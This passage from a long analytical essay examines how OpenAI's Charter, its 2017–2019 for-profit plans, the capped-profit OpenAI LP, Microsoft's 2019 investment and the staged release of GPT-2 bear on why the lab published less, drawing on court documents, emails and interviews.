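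The achievements OpenAI listed in its returns also changed. For 2016 it listed its research papers and the launch of Gym. For 2018 it listed the Charter, two appearances before Congress, new programmes for fellows and scholars, a robot hand and a team of bots for the game Dota 2, but not GPT-1. The omission is a small point, since GPT-1 may have looked unimportant by November 2019, when OpenAI had already released a much larger successor.

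### The Charter and the plan for a company

When OpenAI predicted in the Charter that it would publish less, eleven months before OpenAI LP, it did not yet have investors to repay, but it may have been expecting them. According to a timeline that OpenAI published during its dispute with Musk, the two sides had agreed by summer 2017 that a for-profit was the next step. The Charter's wording leaves room for one. OpenAI called its duty to humanity its "primary" fiduciary duty, which implies that there could be others, and it followed the line about resources with a promise to minimise conflicts of interest among "employees and stakeholders". But a charity can have conflicts of interest too, and neither phrase proves that OpenAI had investors in mind.

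Sutskever's email is better evidence against the explanation based on corporate structure, because he wrote it about eighteen months before that agreement. The Charter largely repeats his forecast publicly, and by then the risk of misuse by criminals and governments was plausibly part of the reasoning.

The Charter is fairly weak evidence of motive. OpenAI controlled the behaviour it was predicting, so a later decline in publishing would not show that the concerns were well founded. The forecast was also useful to OpenAI whatever its motive, because when it withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019, it could quote the Charter to show that it had expected to publish less.

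The prediction about safety and policy research is easier to test. If OpenAI withheld models out of concern for safety, it should have kept publishing work that helped others make AI safer. A company protecting its products could also publish much of that work, so its publication would not rule out a commercial motive. But if OpenAI had also cut back on safety research that posed no risk of misuse, that would count against the safety explanation.

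## OpenAI LP: the for-profit plans, the March 2019 launch and Microsoft's first investment

OpenAI's leaders were already looking for investors when they published the Charter in April 2018. They had agreed with Musk in summer 2017 that OpenAI's next step should be a for-profit company, and in March 2018 they were pitching commercial plans to Microsoft. OpenAI LP legally existed by September 2018. OpenAI announced it on 11 March 2019, about twenty months after the first serious talks about a for-profit.

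### The for-profit talks of 2017

In November 2015, before OpenAI was founded, Musk told Altman that it would probably be better to have an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. The founders chose a charity anyway, but they reconsidered the structure in 2017 because of the cost of computing.

In early 2016 Sutskever thought that new ideas mattered more than large computer clusters. But in June 2017 he wrote, in an email that OpenAI released during its dispute with Musk, that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to be competitive. A month later he estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He also wanted an "overwhelming hardware advantage", partly through exclusive access to chips designed by the start-up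 Cerebras.

This supports the competition-and-cost explanation. OpenAI was a charity with no investors, and its research director was planning to get ahead of rivals by keeping scarce hardware for OpenAI. He was writing about chips, though, and did not propose in the published part of the email that OpenAI publish less.

On 13 July 2017 Brockman reported that Musk thought the nonprofit structure had been right early on but might no longer be, and said that he and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later Musk sent them an article about China's plans for AI. He wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and that this was maybe another reason to change course. Brockman replied that OpenAI should become an AI research and hardware company in 2018, and a government project at some later point.

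Musk did not explain how becoming a company would keep anything from China. But his remark makes sense only if OpenAI was going to keep some of its work private, because nobody needs to steal work that has been published. The motives for the change were mixed from the start, since Musk gave a security reason and his colleagues wanted it mainly for the money.

In August, after OpenAI's bot beat top players at Dota 2, Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step. Six weeks of negotiations followed. He wanted 50% to 60% of the shares, the post of chief executive and initial control of the board. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted his terms, but on 20 September they wrote to him that the arrangement could give him absolute control over AGI.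 He replied nine minutes later that discussions were over.

In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the idea of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. The structure explanation is about investors, but if a company also gives shares to its researchers, the people who decide what to publish have a financial stake too.

They still wanted a company after the talks collapsed. Brockman's notes from 6 November 2017, which became evidence in Musk's lawsuit, include the line "we truly want the b-corp", meaning the public benefit corporation. He wrote that they should not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk. Musk's lawyers quoted these lines as proof of deceit. OpenAI's *The truth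 Elon left out* (2026) published longer extracts and replied that Brockman was explaining why they could not accept Musk's demand for a commitment. On either reading, their first choice was a company under acceptable control and their second was a well-funded nonprofit. Failing both, they would leave and start something of their own.

In January 2018 they considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a public sale of newly created digital tokens, which would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. Musk agreed in mid-January but withdrew his support by the end of the month.

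Brockman answered him on 31 January with a long email about the future. He wrote that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit", but also reported a "very large appetite for investments" among the people they had approached and said that Altman was working on another way to raise money. He called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool" and wrote that, to keep it, OpenAI had to be "perceived as" providing a public good to researchers and keeping other laboratories honest and open by its example.

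Further down, commenting on a chart of papers at a machine-learning conference, Brockman wrote, "We don't encourage paper writing". That seems to conflict with the founding statement, which encouraged publication. But the statement also covered blog posts and code, and Brockman may have meant only that OpenAI did not make conference acceptances a goal. Still, OpenAI had no investors at the time, so the change in its corporate structure can explain this shift only if the plan for a company was already affecting how OpenAI worked.

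### Kevin Scott's email of March 2018

Microsoft knew OpenAI as a demanding customer. According to the technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk case, Altman negotiated a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft in 2016, spread over three years. In August 2017 OpenAI asked for far more, to train its Dota 2 bots. A Microsoft cloud executive called the cost "a non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google. By January 2018 Altman wanted an expanded deal, but Microsoft could not find an internal sponsor for it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

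By March 2018, OpenAI had told Microsoft about its plan for a commercial arm. On 7 March, Scott wrote to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and others that he wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plan. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort to gather machine-learning talent so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

Scott explained the email in court in 2026, GeekWire reported. He said he had been asking whether OpenAI was entitled to pursue the plans it was pitching, not raising larger questions about its mission. The donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a Microsoft director. He also said that when he wrote the email he did not know whether OpenAI was releasing its technology as open source. Musk's lawyer then showed him an earlier email in which Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief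 scientist, wrote that OpenAI had "been sharing their work openly, per their basic tenet". Scott confirmed that he had received it.

The part about Hoffman is believable. The part about open source is harder to accept, since Scott had himself contrasted open with closed, though he may have used both words loosely. The email is good evidence that a well-informed outsider expected a commercial OpenAI to be closed. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI had decided to be closed, because Scott may have assumed that a company would keep its work to itself. Bloomberg Government reported that the judge thought there was "considerable evidence" about what Microsoft knew. But the jury found in Microsoft's favour because Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

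OpenAI published its Charter, which warned that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, about a month after Scott's email to Nadella. OpenAI therefore already had commercial plans when it issued the warning, although that doesn't show that the stated concerns were false. It gave away GPT-1 three months after the email, so whatever it had told Microsoft, it was not yet withholding its language models.

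### From registration to announcement

In a motion asking the court to rule for it without a trial, OpenAI (2025) stated that it decided in 2018 to create a for-profit subsidiary. Altman sent Musk a four-page term sheet that year, which Musk admitted at the trial he had not read in full, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. OpenAI (2025) stated in its counterclaims against Musk that OpenAI, L.P. was formed under Delaware law on 19 September 2018, nearly six months before the public heard of it.

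Later that year Scott had dinner with Altman in Menlo Park. He testified that this was where he learned about the new "capped profit" structure, which he found "surprising and interesting", and about a $500 million funding round. He also learned that Hoffman was investing in the new company and joining the nonprofit's board.

On 17 December Altman told Musk by email that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. But the nonprofit's $2.2 million of net assets would have covered only about two weeks of spending at its 2018 rate, so Altman must have been counting on other money, possibly donors' pledges but more likely the investment round. If it was the round, OpenAI was depending on investors, or on their promises, two months before it withheld the full GPT-2.

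### How OpenAI LP worked

A limited partnership has a general partner, which runs the business, and limited partners, who share the returns without running it. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) named the nonprofit as the general partner. The limited partners were investors and employees. Most of OpenAI's staff moved to the partnership, which had around 100 employees working on AI capabilities, safety and policy. The nonprofit kept its educational programmes and some policy work.

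OpenAI reported in its California filing for 2020 that the nonprofit had also contributed "tangible and intangible assets" to the partnership. Intangible assets usually include software and patents. In 2016 OpenAI had told the tax authorities that it intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed.

The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission, including any payout to investors or staff. Every investor and employee also signed an agreement that the partnership's duty to the Charter came first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake. OpenAI printed this warning in a purple box at the start of the paperwork.

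The cap limited what each investor could take out. For the first round OpenAI set it at 100 times the investment. TechCrunch used the example of someone who invests $10 million, for whom the cap is $1 billion:

| What the $10 million stake earns | The investor gets | The nonprofit gets |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

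Up to the first billion dollars, the investor gains as much from each extra dollar as an investor in an ordinary company would. The cap matters only if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, so it did little to weaken any interest investors had in OpenAI's early revenue or in protecting the models that might generate it.

OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each limited partner and expected it to fall in later rounds. By 2021, Altman was saying the cap was in "single digits", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

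OpenAI did not mention papers, code, patents or open source in the announcement. Its stated goal was to "share the benefits with the world", which recalls the distinction Sutskever drew in 2016 between sharing the fruits of AI and sharing the science. The partnership's commitment to put the Charter first did not oblige it to publish either, since OpenAI had predicted in the Charter that it would publish less. TechCrunch nevertheless began its report by suggesting that OpenAI might "not be quite so open going forward".

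OpenAI's own statements gave little reason to expect that. It said that its day-to-day work was not changing and that it was focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to make a return only once it had created safe AGI. A company with nothing to sell before AGI would have had little commercial reason to hide its research, beyond staying ahead of its rivals, but OpenAI kept to this plan for only about four months.

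### The argument over the new structure

OpenAI needed far more money than donors were giving it. It received about $133 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020, according to its motion, but said in the announcement that it expected to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. Fortune (2019) pointed out that the nonprofit paid market rates for computing, while many corporate laboratories didn't because they belonged to companies with huge cloud businesses.

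Even a well-funded charity might still have lost researchers to companies that could offer them shares. Brockman had told Musk in January 2018 that pay was almost the only reason OpenAI lost people. The partnership could offer something like a start-up's shares while leaving a nonprofit board in charge. Not For Private Gain, a later campaign to keep the nonprofit in control, described the structure in *An Open Letter* as a way to use market forces without letting them overwhelm the charitable purpose.

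Critics doubted that this would work. Vice's *OpenAI’s Mission to Benefit Humanity Now Includes Seeking Profit* said OpenAI now existed partly to enrich venture capitalists and was sarcastic about the "extremely modest" caps.

The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan wrote about the критics and supporters of the change in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* the day after the announcement, though he didn't share the post widely until later. He thought many of the critics felt betrayed because they had valued OpenAI as a laboratory without a company's incentives. Since OpenAI had converted once, it might go further, and he asked how anyone could know that the limit on returns would not later rise from 100 times to 1,000, or that directors with a stake would not use their wealth to influence the board. In his account, the supporters mostly believed that AGI might arrive soon and that OpenAI would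 have no influence over it without a great deal of money.

Irpan found OpenAI's reasoning consistent. If AGI could come soon from a lot of computing and a few new insights, OpenAI had to pay for the computing. His verdict was "yeah okay, let's see where this goes". He thought the critics understood this argument but doubted that OpenAI believed it, and suspected it was a front for staying solvent. He connected their anger with the quarrel over GPT-2 a month earlier, when many of the same people had accused OpenAI of using alarm about its own model as publicity.

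Emails released since then show that OpenAI's public argument in 2019 predated the press release. In 2017 Sutskever was privately telling Musk essentially the same thing, that computing decided who could make progress and that AGI might need billions of dollars of hardware. He and Brockman had also admitted that the prospect of money influenced them, though they could still have sincerely believed that AGI was close.

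Irpan's worry about the cap proved justified. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring removed the cap, and investors can now earn unlimited returns, as *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* reported.

### Microsoft's billion dollars

On 22 July 2019, Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, although eighteen months earlier its executives had little interest in having OpenAI as a larger customer.

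Google was one reason for the change. In June 2019 Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he "got very, very worried" when he looked into how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. In a memo that month, he and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, asked Microsoft's board to approve the investment. Scott warned that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results, and that building its own programme would be slow and risky. He also wanted a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what its cloud, Azure, was missing. Gates preferred to develop the technology in-house. Nadella testified that he and Scott prevailed because they found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than other approaches.

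Microsoft (2019) listed three terms in the joint press release. The companies would build new supercomputing technology together, OpenAI would move its services to Azure, and Microsoft would become the "preferred partner" for bringing new AI technologies to market. OpenAI (2019) added in its own post that Microsoft would be its exclusive cloud provider. GeekWire, working from the later court documents, described the deal as $1 billion, with an option for a second billion, in exchange for exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. (In December 2015, when OpenAI launched with Amazon's support, Nadella had wondered how it could stay truly "open" if it was tied to a single company's cloud.)

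OpenAI wrote that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this would mean changing its focus, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead. In March it had hoped to wait until after it created AGI to work out how to make a return. Licensing gave it a much more direct reason to withhold models, since customers will not pay much for weights that anyone can download. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft mentioned publishing in its announcement.

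Microsoft also received powers that neither announcement mentioned. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that GeekWire described, Microsoft would have to approve "Major Decisions", such as restructuring the company, paying money out to the partners, merging with another firm or closing down. These decisions needed the consent of a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution, and Microsoft had contributed 85%.

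This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in March that it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing. After the deal, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to merge. Investors had agreed in writing that the Charter came first, so Microsoft might have been obliged to consent, but the nonprofit could no longer be sure of being able to decide alone. A Microsoft executive testified in 2026 that the company had never refused a request for approval.

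Hood wrote to colleagues on 14 July 2019 that she was "not sure" the cap was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", because it was larger than "90% of public companies". She seems to have been comparing the dollar amount with the total value of those companies. If Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of all contributions, everyone else had put in about $180 million. On first-round terms, those investors alone could have taken out almost $18 billion.

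Hood expected Microsoft to earn much more from Azure than from its capped return. This gave Microsoft an interest in how OpenAI released its models. Anyone with a model's weights could run it on Amazon's computers or their own, whereas an OpenAI service had to run on Azure.

GeekWire's account of 2019 includes no request from Microsoft to withhold a model, and the approval rights it described did not cover what OpenAI published. Most of these documents became public because Musk's side filed them as exhibits, and his lawyers would have had every reason to include such a request if they had found one. But Microsoft did not have to ask, because OpenAI had announced that it would pay for its computing by licensing technology and could see that giving the technology away would lower the price it could charge.

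### Which date to test

The structure explanation implies that OpenAI's behaviour changed at about the time it became a company. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model 25 days before it announced the partnership, so the explanation fails for GPT-2 if the change is dated from the announcement. But the partnership was already almost five months old when OpenAI withheld the model, and Scott had already heard that Hoffman was investing.

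OpenAI's leaders wanted a company by summer 2017 but had no investors, and they still released GPT-1 in June 2018. This suggests that planning a company was not enough to make OpenAI secretive. It is weak evidence, however, because GPT-1 was cheap to copy and hard to sell.

Autumn 2018 is the fairest starting point for pressure from investors, since the partnership was registered in September and was raising money by the end of the year. GPT-2 came after that, so the timing is consistent with the view that the new corporate structure led OpenAI to withhold the model, but does not prove it. However, OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, when it had more investors than in February and had promised to license its technology. Anyone who thinks investors were behind the withholding has to explain why they did not prevent the release.

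A narrower claim, that OpenAI closed its models because it had begun to sell them, should be dated from July 2019. It can't explain the February 2019 decision about GPT-2, but it fits GPT-3 well, including the exclusive licence that Microsoft received in September 2020. It is also close to the explanation based on competition and cost, since OpenAI was selling technology to pay for computing, and a charity with the same bills might have done the same.

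The fair approach is to decide first whether the supposed cause is investors or sales, and then use the corresponding date for every model. Otherwise, with several dates available, it is easy to pick the one that suits the conclusion.

In April 2020 OpenAI amended the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, replacing the clause about open-sourcing its technology with a commitment to "seek to distribute" it. Selling access to a model is a way of distributing it, and OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 two months later.

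## GPT-2: withheld in February 2019, released in full in November

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full model, releasing only a paper and a much smaller version. It announced OpenAI LP on 11 March and Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July. During the same months it released larger and larger versions of GPT-2, and on 5 November it put the full model online for anyone to download.

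### What the model could do

GPT-2 worked like GPT-1 on a much larger scale, with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, compared with GPT-1's 117 million. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To avoid low-quality pages without reading them, OpenAI used only pages whose links on the forum Reddit had earned at least three "karma" points from other users.

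A program that predicts the next word can also write text. The user supplies an opening, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats. OpenAI's best-known sample started from two invented sentences about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. In GPT-2's continuation, Dr. Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz, finds the unicorns' valley.

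OpenAI admitted that it had chosen its samples by hand, though it thought them fairly typical. Getting a good one usually took a few tries. About half the attempts were reasonable on subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the results could be poor on technical subjects. GPT-2 also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water.

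How big an advance GPT-2 was depends on the test. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 17.48, slightly better than the previous record of 18.3. One researcher joked on Twitter that this gain of 0.8 had apparently made the model dangerous. But on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, perplexity fell from 99 to 8.6, while accuracy rose only from 59% to 63%. Neither test measures how convincing a page of invented news looks to a reader, which was OpenAI's worry.

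### What OpenAI released, and when

In February OpenAI released the paper, code for generating text, and the weights of a version with 117 million parameters. That was the size of GPT-1, which it had released eight months earlier. It withheld the training code, the dataset, and the weights of three larger versions.

OpenAI released the small model under the same permissive MIT licence as GPT-1, but added a request that people use GPT-2 responsibly and label its output. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, Toby Shevlane doubted that the request was enforceable and knew of no attempt to enforce it.

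In February, OpenAI called its decision to withhold the larger models an experiment, wrote that it was not sure the decision was right, quoted the Charter's warning that it expected to publish less, and said it would discuss the strategy again in six months. It did not promise to release the larger models later. It first described its approach as "staged release" in May.

| Date in 2019 | New weights from OpenAI | Other material |
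|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million parameters | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 345 million | Samples of output from all four sizes, and part of the training text |
| 20 August | 774 million (first given as 762 million) | Six-month follow-up |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Report on the staged release |

For the May release, OpenAI listed the factors it had weighed, including how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help the model needed, any sign of misuse, demand for good uses, and how soon others might publish something similar. It thought many groups could already train a model as capable as the 345-million-parameter version, so there was less to gain from withholding it.

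### How OpenAI reached the decision

Shevlane interviewed OpenAI staff about the decision, and most of his account comes from a senior employee he calls Cameron. Cameron said that people at OpenAI tried out GPT-2 during its development in 2018 and wondered whether they had made "deep fakes for text". Some told him not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Another employee also mentioned the political background, including false stories on Facebook around the 2016 and 2018 elections.

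The worry grew as the model improved during training. Around December or January, Cameron sat in an airport using it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted samples for his colleagues and noted how many attempts each had taken, so nobody would think he was showing only the best. He said his colleagues became much more alarmed.

OpenAI had another motive besides preventing misuse. Cameron said that withholding the model was also "a symbolic thing", and Robin, a member of the policy team, agreed that it was partly symbolic. They expected more dangerous models within a few years and wanted researchers to get used to holding work back before it really mattered. By this reasoning, GPT-2 only had to be worrying enough to start an argument about withholding research, even if it was not very dangerous itself.

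Another reason was a post about Transformer-XL, a related design for language models, which Google researchers published on 29 January 2019, 16 days before OpenAI's announcement. The post listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its "exciting potential applications". Cameron and his colleagues concluded that other laboratories would soon start talking about the same ability and would release their models in the usual way. He remembered thinking, "We should try and frame this."

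This is a kind of competition, but over how people would talk about the technology. Nothing in Cameron's story suggests that OpenAI wanted to keep a product from Google, which evidently could build its own. The Google post also gives a reason for OpenAI to have spoken up in mid-February that is unrelated to the launch of OpenAI LP.

The interviews have limits. Shevlane conducted them between 2019 and 2021, and Cameron spoke in 2020 or later, when he knew how events had turned out. Readers cannot check what a pseudonymous employee's job was or what he stood to gain from a flattering account. Shevlane was studying how researchers deal with risk, and his account of the decision does not mention the investors OpenAI was trying to attract at the time. Policy staff may not have known what those investors wanted. Shevlane wrote that he did not take everything his interviewees told him at face value.

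Cameron said that the decision was partly symbolic and that Google's plans had influenced it. Both claims are easier to believe because they are slightly embarrassing, and an employee who only wanted to defend OpenAI would have had little reason to volunteer them.

### What OpenAI learned while it waited

A staged release is useful only if someone learns something between stages. OpenAI tried to do this partly by offering outside researchers the larger models, under agreements that restricted them to an approved project and forbade them to share the model. Some received the model itself, and others could only send it requests through a secure interface.

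By August OpenAI had named four such groups. One was studying how susceptible people are to digital disinformation, and another how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2. The other two worked on biases in its output and on detecting text it had written. That was very few groups for a model that much of the field wanted to examine. Cameron recalled a colleague warning him in April, about two months after OpenAI began withholding the model, that they were "nowhere near" having enough research to make good decisions about release.

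Detection was the easiest problem for outsiders to work on, because it did not require the model's weights. In May OpenAI published about 250,000 text samples for each model size and setting it tried. These included samples from the two largest models, so researchers could study their output without being able to run them. Along with the samples, OpenAI released a simple detector for others to improve on. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists the detector among the year's events.

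How hard generated text is to detect depends on how the software picks words. In top-k sampling, it considers only the most likely words at each step, such as the top 100. Human writers occasionally use a word outside that list, so a detector can look for the absence of such words. OpenAI used a version of top-k sampling for the samples in its announcement. A forger with the model's weights could choose words differently and make the text harder to catch, so a detector's success against top-k text is weak evidence that it would work against a determined opponent. OpenAI's dataset partly allowed for this by including samples made with and without the cut-off.

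Even a good detector helps only if it is used. Shevlane asked whether websites would pay to screen everything with a detector and whether their users would accept the screening. Rowan Zellers, who led a team that built a fake-news generator and a detector for it, conceded that platforms would have to adopt such tools and that readers would have to care whether the news was real.

The report that OpenAI published in November was cautiously optimistic about actual misuse. It found that the feared machine-written disinformation had not yet appeared on public platforms. This is only partly reassuring, because the most convincing forgeries would go unnoticed, and OpenAI had acknowledged in May that it had to rely partly on experts' inferences about uses it couldn't observe.

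For most of the period, propagandists could download only models weaker than the one OpenAI was worried about. An absence of abuse in June 2019 is some evidence about the risk of the model with 345 million parameters, but very little about the risk of the one with 1.5 billion. A better test began in late August, when two students published a model almost as good as the largest GPT-2, eleven weeks before OpenAI's final release.

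### Two attempts to rebuild GPT-2

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June 2019 that he had rebuilt the largest GPT-2 and would publish the weights unless somebody changed his mind. He told Shevlane that he distrusted authority and had seen OpenAI as a big entity "hoarding information". He also said the project appealed to him more because OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into something mysterious and scary, and it was "much cooler to do something scary".

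He spent about 200 hours on it and estimated that he used $43,000 of computing, which Google provided for free. He had little experience with the tools. He thought OpenAI's released code was about 80% of what he needed, and he had to write the rest, mainly the code for loading data and running the training.

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published his announcement, and by the next day was on a call with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and some of GPT-2's authors. Clark described possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published, with examples from Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. The call left Leahy more worried but still inclined to release his model.

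Then Leahy spoke to Buck, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on making superintelligent AI safe. Buck did not think publishing the model would do much direct harm. But he argued that laboratories would one day have dangerous systems, and that withholding GPT-2 was an early step towards a norm of making such systems safe before releasing them. Leahy changed his mind at once. He thought researchers who were unsure about a model should be able to take their time without being mocked. He did not want to be remembered as the first person to break a useful norm, so he did not release his model.

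Leahy's model was much worse than the real GPT-2. Zellers thought Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data, and that another month and more money would have produced far better results. So the episode is weak evidence that an undergraduate could match OpenAI in 2019, but it shows how close one could get with a powerful sponsor. It also shows that someone could accept the case for withholding GPT-2 without finding the model itself very alarming.

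Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model on 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its second-largest GPT-2 model. By their reported perplexity scores, their model was generally a little worse than OpenAI's largest and better than its second-largest. They had wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get access. They had emailed some of its authors for technical advice and received no reply, and they did not consult OpenAI's policy team before publishing.

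They used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google. Their announcement originally included that figure, but they removed it after a reader asked who had half a million dollars lying around. Gokaslan said most of the computing was wasted, since they had trained ten models and the first was the best. He thought someone prepared to wait more than a month could replicate the model for under $10,000. Shevlane's estimate for a replication was higher, at $25,000 to $50,000, and researchers at the software company Salesforce put the cost of training GPT-2 at $250,000.

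Google's generosity also had a commercial side, because its cloud business rents out TPUs, chips that Google designs. Programmers have to adapt the code for a large model to the chip it runs on. If students published a working GPT-2 for TPUs, anyone who built on their work would find it easier to rent from Google than to rewrite the code for a competitor's chips. Gokaslan told Shevlane that GPT-2 was "really good marketing" for TPUs. He also said Google's team had asked him and Cohen to release their model quietly, because Leahy had attracted too much attention.

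OpenAI therefore had to persuade not only the few laboratories that could afford to copy its work, but also anyone a cloud company was willing to sponsor. In September Salesforce published a slightly larger model called CTRL, and Zellers's team released its largest fake-news generator. After that, OpenAI's secrecy protected very little. Cameron admitted that the spread of such models contributed to the decision to release GPT-2 in full. He did not call it the only reason, and OpenAI waited another eleven weeks after the Brown students published, which suggests that it was not simply reacting to them.

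### The dispute over withholding

OpenAI's decision to withhold the model divided opinion immediately. The day after the announcement, the research and teaching group fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which set out a case for release because few people had yet made one thoughtfully. The essay took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model, and said that a proper answer needed people from several fields and a good knowledge of their history. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* sided with OpenAI. Some people had pointed out that society had coped with Photoshop, but the essay argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

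Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was advertising. It had briefed a handful of journalists before the announcement, and some researchers were angry that reporters could try the model before they could. Others suspected that OpenAI was generating excitement to attract investment. Shevlane pointed out that a laboratory in this position can hardly avoid the suspicion, because the new and powerful ability that makes a model risky also earns scientists credit. This makes it difficult to warn about one's own work without seeming to boast.

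OpenAI answered that people besides researchers needed the warning. It had asked governments to monitor the spread of AI, and Robin told Shevlane that researchers were essential to settling how to publish but might not be the people to solve misuse. That is a good reason to talk to the press, but it does not explain why journalists should have had access first.

A related complaint was that GPT-2 belonged to the mainstream of research, and that OpenAI should not have treated its own model as special. The complaint has some merit, because withholding can delay only what is new, so it draws attention to new dangers and away from others that may be just as serious. OpenAI warned about misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam, but not surveillance, although language models can also help to sort and search other people's messages. Shevlane noted that withholding GPT-2 would have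 made little difference to surveillance, because Google had already released BERT, which was good at sorting text but much weaker at writing it.

Researchers also objected that they couldn't study the model without being able to run it. No single paper can cover everything a large model does, and a scientist who has the weights can test OpenAI's claims, look for biases or work on defences. Zellers went further and said that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because adversaries would build better generators while researchers had no defence ready. OpenAI had offered his group only an online demonstration of a smaller version, with no access to the weights and no way to change how the software chose words.

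OpenAI offered the partnerships and the published samples instead. Robin added that AI researchers could help a lot with detection, but that how GPT-2 might be used to topple a government was a question for experts on disinformation. A researcher at a large academic laboratory told Shevlane more bluntly that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced great defences against nuclear weapons. Openness does not always help the defender, but OpenAI's partnerships were too small to satisfy people who had good reasons to want the model. Some of them built their own, which shortened the delay OpenAI was trying to create.

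The practical objection was that any delay would be trivial. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results "within a month or two". OpenAI had already acknowledged in February that some researchers could rebuild the model. It claimed only that its strategy would initially limit how many did so and give people time to discuss the consequences.

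Just over six months passed before anyone could download a model of similar quality. The professor may have been right about what was possible, but his estimate poorly predicted what people would do. One reason Shevlane called the staged release a partial success was that several other groups held back their large models until OpenAI released its own.

Six months is respectable by later standards. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering it as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Some people still recommended staged release in 2023. It is unclear whether staging GPT-2's release was worth the trouble. If the danger was mostly in the future, the benefit was the precedent, which could backfire if people remember the first warning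 as a false alarm.

### Investors, safety and rivals

OpenAI's full release of GPT-2 in November 2019 is evidence against the belief that investors made it withhold the model, but weaker evidence than it seems. By then at least three comparable models were freely available, so a company interested only in money would have lost little by releasing another and might have gained some goodwill.

The release of 20 August is a better test of whether OpenAI was holding its models back for investors or customers. Microsoft had announced its investment four weeks earlier, and OpenAI had just said that it would fund itself by licensing technology. The Brown students had not yet published their copy. OpenAI still released its second-largest GPT-2 model, which is hard to explain if its motive was commercial. It might have expected the students to publish, since they had written to OpenAI, and Leahy had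 shown in June that copying the model was feasible. But a company reluctant to release its models could have waited to see whether they did.

OpenAI had also licensed the first version so that anyone could sell it. A laboratory protecting a future product would probably have forbidden commercial use, or at least said nothing about releasing the rest.

A subtler version of the argument is more plausible. OpenAI was raising money that winter, and a model too worrying to release made it look like a laboratory with something remarkable. Headlines about the withheld model could have attracted investors, and any such effect would have come before the full release in November. Nadella later testified that it was OpenAI's work on language models that had won him over. However, Cameron said that people inside OpenAI had worried for months before any headlines, and that the staff had expected a bad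 reception. He was speaking afterwards, and a company can be worried and still want attention, so the publicity motive remains possible, but Shevlane's interviews contain no direct evidence for it.

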